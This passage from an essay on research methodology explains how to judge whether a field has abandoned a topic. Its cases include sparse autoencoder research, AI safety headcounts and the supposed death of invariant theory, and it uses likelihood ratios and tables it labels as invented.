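The later papers are much more informative. If researchers everywhere had given up on SAEs in March 2025, a new design such as *SoftSAE* would have been unlikely to appear 14 months later, and the survey would probably not have found 66 studies from 2026. DeepMind's team withdrew from one line of SAE research, but the wider community did not abandon the topic. But these papers can't show what the same groups are starting now. If no one started an SAE paper after October 2026, then with the delays in the example, new preprints would still appear until July 2027 and conference papers until March 2028.

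## What evidence would show that a topic was abandoned

In several of the cases so far, the publication count fell while people were still doing the work, and in the last one it rose even though a team had withdrawn. A sceptic could object that if one can always blame a fall on secrecy, a new name or a slow journal, nobody could ever show that researchers had abandoned a topic.

The objection fails because these other explanations have consequences that anyone can check. If researchers have renamed the topic, people can read their new papers. If an employer keeps the work secret, it still has to pay people to do it. If the papers are only late, they will appear within a few years. Someone who still blames delay after five years, or secrecy after former staff have described how the project closed, has to add new assumptions, and each one makes the explanation less probable.

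### Combining evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that researchers have abandoned a topic, so the odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The publication count then falls, which is twice as likely if they have abandoned the topic as if they haven't. The odds double to 0.5, a probability of 33%. If the researchers also announce that they have stopped, which is 20 times as likely if they have abandoned the topic, the odds rise to 10 and the probability to 91%.

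Multiplying the two ratios is correct only if the fall and the announcement are independent pieces of evidence. The fall must not itself make the announcement more likely, whether or not researchers have abandoned the topic. The next table uses 1,250 invented topics to show what happens when this condition fails.

| | Abandoned | Still studied | Share abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 250 | 1,000 | 20% |
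| The count fell | 200 | 400 | 33% |
| The count fell, and the researchers announced that they had stopped | 80 | 8 | 91% |
| The count fell, and a commentator who had seen the fall declared the topic dead | 80 | 160 | 33% |

For 40% of abandoned topics, researchers announce that they have stopped work. They also do this for 2% of other topics, perhaps because one group has left while others continue. The commentator declares 40% of the topics with falling publication counts dead, without knowing anything else about them. His statement therefore adds no evidence beyond the fall itself, and the probability that the topic was abandoned stays at 33%.

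Many real statements are based partly on the chart and partly on other information. Suppose an expert who has seen the chart and talked to colleagues would say the topic was abandoned in 40% of the cases where it was and 10% of the cases where it wasn't. The expert's statement then raises the probability of abandonment to 67%. The likelihood ratio for the second piece of evidence should therefore be calculated only among topics whose publication count has already fallen.

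A lack of announcements is weak evidence of continued work. In the table, 120 abandoned topics and 392 others have a falling count and no announcement, so the lack of an announcement lowers the probability of abandonment from 33% to 23%. The probability doesn't fall further because researchers often drop a topic without saying so.

### Statements of stopping

A dated statement by the people who did the work, with their reasons, is usually the best single piece of evidence. MIRI's 2020 announcement and DeepMind's 2025 post on sparse autoencoders are examples. But such a statement is evidence only about the people who make it, and readers can easily mistake it for evidence about a whole field.

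This happened to invariant theory after David Hilbert left it. An invariant is a quantity computed from an expression's coefficients that stays the same under certain changes of variables. For example, in x² + 4xy + y², squaring half the middle coefficient and subtracting the product of the outer two gives 2² − 1 × 1 = 3. Replacing x with x + y gives x² + 6xy + 6y², and the same calculation gives 3² − 1 × 6 = 3 again. In 1868 Paul Gordan proved that one can build all the invariants of expressions in two variables from a finite list, and he showed how to construct the list. Hilbert extended the result to any number of variables in 1890, but he proved only that a finite list must exist.

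According to Encyclopaedia Italiana's *Invariant Theory* (2003), Hilbert claimed in 1893 to have completed all the subject's major tasks, and did no more research on it. Later writers often took his assessment at face value and pronounced the theory dead. The numbers of researchers and papers did fall considerably by about 1900, but neither reached zero. Eduard Study later wrote a textbook that opposed Hilbert's approach, and Hilbert himself included a problem about invariants in his 1900 list of 23 open problems.

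Ten later statements that invariant theory had died would not be ten independent pieces of evidence, because many of them probably come from Hilbert's verdict.

A good reason to stop working on a topic is also not evidence that anyone stopped. Charles Fisher points out in *The Last Invariant Theorists* that Kurt Gödel proved that one of Hilbert's later goals, establishing that mathematics is consistent and complete, was unattainable. Hilbert and others kept working on mathematical logic anyway because it had many other questions.

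### Following the authors

An investigator can also look up what the authors of the earlier papers are doing now.

1. Choose an early period and list everyone who produced at least two works on the topic, including forum posts. People who write a single paper come and go on every topic.
2. Match each person's names, pseudonyms and employers, so that a new job or signature doesn't look like a departure.
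3. Collect everything these people released in a later period, and wait until the usual publication delay has passed.
4. Read the works and sort the authors by the question they now study. Two readers should do this separately, without knowing which answer the investigator expects.
5. Repeat the procedure for a comparison topic that nobody suspects of decline, because some people leave every topic.
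6. List the authors who appear only in the later period.

The next table gives an invented result.

| What the authors do in the later period | Suspected topic | Comparison topic |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | 6 | 27 |
| Renamed topic | 14 | 3 |
| Other topic | 12 | 13 |
| Left research | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 40 | 50 |

A keyword search for the old name would find only 6 of the 40 authors, which would look like a loss of 85%. But 20 of the 40, or 50%, still study the same question, compared with 60% for the comparison topic. Chance could easily produce a gap of 10 percentage points between groups this small, so these authors seem to have left at a fairly normal rate. If the 14 in the second row had instead moved to unrelated problems, only 15% would still study the question, compared with 60% for the comparison topic, and that would be strong evidence of a retreat.

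Some of the eight people who seem to have left research may have joined a company that doesn't publish their work. If all eight were still studying the question there, the figure for the suspected topic would rise from 50% to 70%. The investigator should report that range or ask the eight people whether they still study the question.

Abandonment is harder to identify when an author keeps the subject but changes the method. Emmy Noether wrote her 1907 thesis on the invariants of ternary quartics, which are expressions of degree four in three variables. Kung and Rota (1984), in *The Invariant Theory of Binary Forms*, write that this problem persuaded her to quit invariant theory. Yet *The Noether theorems in context* (2020) credits her with further work on invariants between 1910 and 1915 and four articles on the invariants of finite groups in 1916. It also reports that she distanced herself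 from her early work because she thought it needlessly computational.

Noether described the change herself when she applied for her habilitation, the German qualification for university teaching. In the extract printed in *The Life and Times of Emmy Noether*, she puts her thesis and one later paper under formal invariants, which she calls natural for a student of Gordan. She presents one of her newer papers on invariants as an application of her work on systems of rational functions. She had given up Gordan's way of calculating but was still proving theorems about invariants, so an investigator sorting her papers by title would have put her under "same topic", while one sorting by method might have chosen "other topic".

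### Recruitment and the supposed death of invariant theory

The number of new doctoral students and junior staff gives a much earlier warning that a topic is being abandoned than the publication count does, because papers can keep appearing for years after recruitment stops. Suppose 40 people work on a topic and each has a one in eight chance of leaving in any year, so the group needs 5 recruits a year to keep its size. If recruitment stops, about half the group will still be there after five years and about a quarter after ten, so the publication count will fall slowly.

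Fisher studied how a mathematical specialty can fail to replace its members. His *The death of a mathematical theory* (1966) treated invariant theory as a dead subject. His 1967 article used obituaries, college histories, biographical dictionaries and records of doctorates to trace careers, including those of students of leading figures such as James Joseph Sylvester. He argued that disputes over whether invariant theory was too computational or lacked importance could continue, and ended only when one of the groups disappeared. He thought that scientists usually expect good work to attract attention by itself, and that they notice the need for "a generation of successors" only when a specialty is rising, declining or under attack.

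Biographies are suitable evidence for whether a school trained successors, but Fisher's selection was narrow. He concentrated on Britain, America and Germany because he thought other mathematicians played little part in the debate about the theory's "death". *La géométrie algébrique de Noether à Noether*, a history of algebraic geometry, describes a continuous flow of papers that responded to Hilbert's work on invariants and to Leopold Kronecker's work. Some were by Hungarian mathematicians whom historians had largely forgotten. Fisher's choice of countries would have excluded them.

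A hostile reviewer of *The death of a mathematical theory* objected that Fisher did not make clear whether his statistics covered the whole theory or only its algebraic part, and that he never compared invariant theory with other old branches of mathematics. The reviewer pointed out that the calculus taught 70 years earlier had also disappeared, and that other mathematicians had integrated essential parts of invariant theory into their own fields. Fisher himself had identified two groups that still used the theory, one in algebraic geometry and one in the mechanics of continuous materials. He credited the second group, led by half a dozen men, with at least 20 papers.

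The reviewer's tone is harsh, and some of the complaints are guesses about how Fisher worked. But the lack of a comparison is a serious fault, because without one we can't tell whether invariant theory lost people faster than mathematics normally replaces its specialties.

The later history also counts against the word "death". *On cyclic invariants of the free associative algebra* (2026), itself new research on invariants, says that the first paper on a version of the theory in which xy and yx are different appeared in 1936, when many mathematicians thought the subject was over. In the 1950s a mathematician answered the question about invariants in Hilbert's list by finding a case with no finite basis. In 1965, the year before Fisher's study, David Mumford published his geometric invariant theory, which used ideas from Hilbert's 1893 paper. By 2001 the practical construction of invariants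 had made a strong comeback. *The Theory of Invariants and Interaction Symmetries* (Dowker, 2001) attributed this largely to computer algebra and to applications in image recognition and computer-aided design.

Even the part of invariant theory that looked most clearly dead was later revived. Nineteenth-century German mathematicians had calculated invariants with a compact notation called the symbolic method. Fisher's reviewer thought this method was the only thing that had really died, because people had forgotten it and no other field had taken it over, but could imagine a genius one day finding new uses for it. In 1984 Kung and Rota published a rigorous version and used it to prove the main theorems of the subject. They traced the idea to a 1964 paper by Rota.

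Kung and Rota thought earlier mathematicians had dropped many of the problems because they lacked the necessary methods from combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. As late as 1984, nobody had a complete list even for the ternary quartic that Noether had worked on. So Hilbert had settled whether a finite list exists, but the question of what is on it was dormant. The researchers who returned to that question used tools from other fields and didn't need an unbroken line of teachers and students.

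Fisher's evidence about recruitment could therefore support a claim that one school had died out in one country, but not that the subject was dead for good, because no evidence from the time could have ruled out a revival. A claim of abandonment should cover a stated period, so that it can remain true even if someone takes up the question again 50 years later.

### Money, posts and surveys of current work

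Grants and budgets have dates that can show when a group lost its funding, and a group that loses its funding often has to stop. But a budget usually covers several projects, as MIRI's did in 2020. A group may also continue the work without a grant, either in its spare time or at another employer. Funding records are most useful when they name the topic and the people, as a grant for a single doctoral project does.

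It also helps to know who fills a post when someone leaves. When Gordan retired from Erlangen in 1910, the university appointed Ernst Fischer, whose influence changed the direction of Noether's algebra. Fisher noted that a new physics professor is more likely than a new mathematics professor to do research similar to the predecessor's. A change of subject after one retirement is therefore weaker evidence in mathematics than in physics that other researchers are leaving the topic too. At an AI company, an investigator could check whether a manager replaced a departing researcher with someone who took over the same experiments. Job advertisements alone are often too general to show this.

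Surveys of current work, such as the yearly shallow reviews of AI safety, can include forum posts and unfinished projects that publication counts miss. But the editors choose the headings, and a heading can disappear while everyone listed under it keeps working on the topic. When comparing two editions, it is therefore better to compare the names of the people listed.

### Two counts of people

Headcounts avoid some of the problems of paper counts but share others. A September 2025 analysis of the field's growth estimated that active organisations had 620 full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. It put annual growth at 21%. The analysis identified the organisations through web searches and estimated most of the staff numbers from their websites.

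These figures are reasonable evidence that the field was growing, but they are much less useful for a single topic because the analysis gives each organisation only one category. All 40 of Anthropic's safety staff are listed under interpretability, although the company also has a large alignment team, and DeepMind's 30 are listed under miscellaneous research. One organisation appears twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other.

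Agent foundations may well have declined, but probably by less than the table suggests. The table lists three active organisations with 8 staff between them, and MIRI with 10 staff and a closing date of 2024, which implies a drop from 18 people in 2023 to 8 in 2025. But in 2026 a MIRI employee said that the institute still had a very small alignment research team. The table also leaves out people who work on agent foundations at DeepMind, because they are in another category.

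One reader pointed out, and the author agreed, that the analysis counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and so misses many academics. Another reader thought that growth had started to level off in 2025. The author replied that the year wasn't over and that the data did not yet include every organisation founded that year. A headcount can therefore show a false slowdown in the latest year, just as a paper count can.

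The June 2026 post *PSA*, which claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, used a much narrower definition. It listed the work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), probably the new organisation Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered individuals as direct, and classed most other safety research, including evaluations, control and policy, as indirect.

One reply, apparently by Paul Christiano of ARC, estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, counting research on supervising AI, how models generalise from their training, and interpretability. He had no obvious reason to widen the definition for ARC's sake, since ARC was already first on the narrow list. The two sides mostly agreed about what people were doing but disagreed about what to call it. The authors later added that their original title was unnecessarily provocative and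 that they weren't confident about which work to count.

The list was also arguably incomplete by its own standard. Commenters asked why MIRI was missing, named other small organisations, and pointed to teams inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Publishing names rather than only a total is a good way to find such gaps, because people who were left out can object.

A list from a single month can't show that a topic was abandoned without an earlier list, based on the same definition, to compare it with. The discussion contains some evidence of a shift. Christiano wrote that researchers had invested much more in incremental improvements than in methods meant to work at any level of capability, partly because many now hope to align slightly superhuman systems first. Another commenter thought theoretical alignment was in a slump because it was hard to see how to apply it to language models. These are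 informed opinions, but an investigator would have to follow individual authors to find out whether researchers had switched topics or newcomers had chosen other work.

### Asking people inside the laboratories

In the same discussion, one commenter raised a problem for all outside headcounts. The commenter thought that people inside the laboratories probably had relevant private information, but that their incentives and the way companies select staff could distort their views. A researcher who believes that current methods will lead to safe superintelligence is presumably more likely to join a laboratory, and may describe ordinary product work as alignment research. Someone who has left in frustration may describe alignment research as ordinary product work.

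Interviews are more reliable when the questions are about facts. An investigator can ask how many people worked on the topic in January and in July, when they ran the last experiment, and who now looks after the code. The investigator should interview both current and former staff and ask how each person knows the answers, because three people who heard about a closure from the same manager provide only one piece of evidence.

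In a large company, each person may know only a small part of the research. Suppose one of a company's ten teams still works on a topic, and members know only about their own team's work. If an investigator interviews people from three teams, there is a 70% chance that none of them knows of the work. If the company has dropped the topic, the chance is 100%, so three negative answers favor abandonment by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4. Negative answers from eight teams would raise the ratio to 5. Interviewing one research manager who oversees all ten teams could be more useful than either, provided that the manager is free to answer honestly.

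### A standard for claims of abandonment

These methods suggest four requirements for anyone who claims that researchers have abandoned a topic.

1. **Name the community and the period.** The claim should also specify how few people may remain. If a single active researcher were enough to refute it, almost no topic would ever qualify, since even invariant theory always had some specialists.
2. **Correct the count.** The investigator should update the source list, allow for publication delay, search for new names and other outlets, and report the count as well as the share. If the fall disappears, it was not evidence in the first place.
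3. **Find at least two independent kinds of evidence.** A corrected count can be one of them, but a second count from the same database can't be the other.
4. **State in advance what would refute the claim.** Otherwise it is easy to dismiss each new paper as an exception or a leftover.

The likelihood ratios show how much evidence the third requirement needs. Raising the chance of abandonment from 20% to 90% means raising the odds from 0.25 to 9, which takes a combined ratio of 36. If the fall in the count contributes a factor of 2, the rest of the evidence has to contribute 18. One clear statement from the people involved could be enough. So could two weaker pieces of evidence with ratios of about 4.2 each, such as a lack of new students and the departure of most of the authors, if the two are independent. They often aren't, because the loss of a grant can cause both.

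The first section's invented example of twelve researchers who studied omissions in machine-written summaries can illustrate a complete claim. A critic might claim that alignment researchers had abandoned the question by the end of 2027, and could agree beforehand to withdraw the claim if more than three of the twelve were still working on the question under any name, or if two new groups had begun to study it. If the twelve had stopped but had a dated plan and the money to resume, the critic would have to call the topic dormant.

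The limits of three researchers and two groups are a matter of judgment, but the critic has to choose them before looking at the work from 2026 and 2027. The critic should also set a date for the final check that leaves time for late papers to appear.
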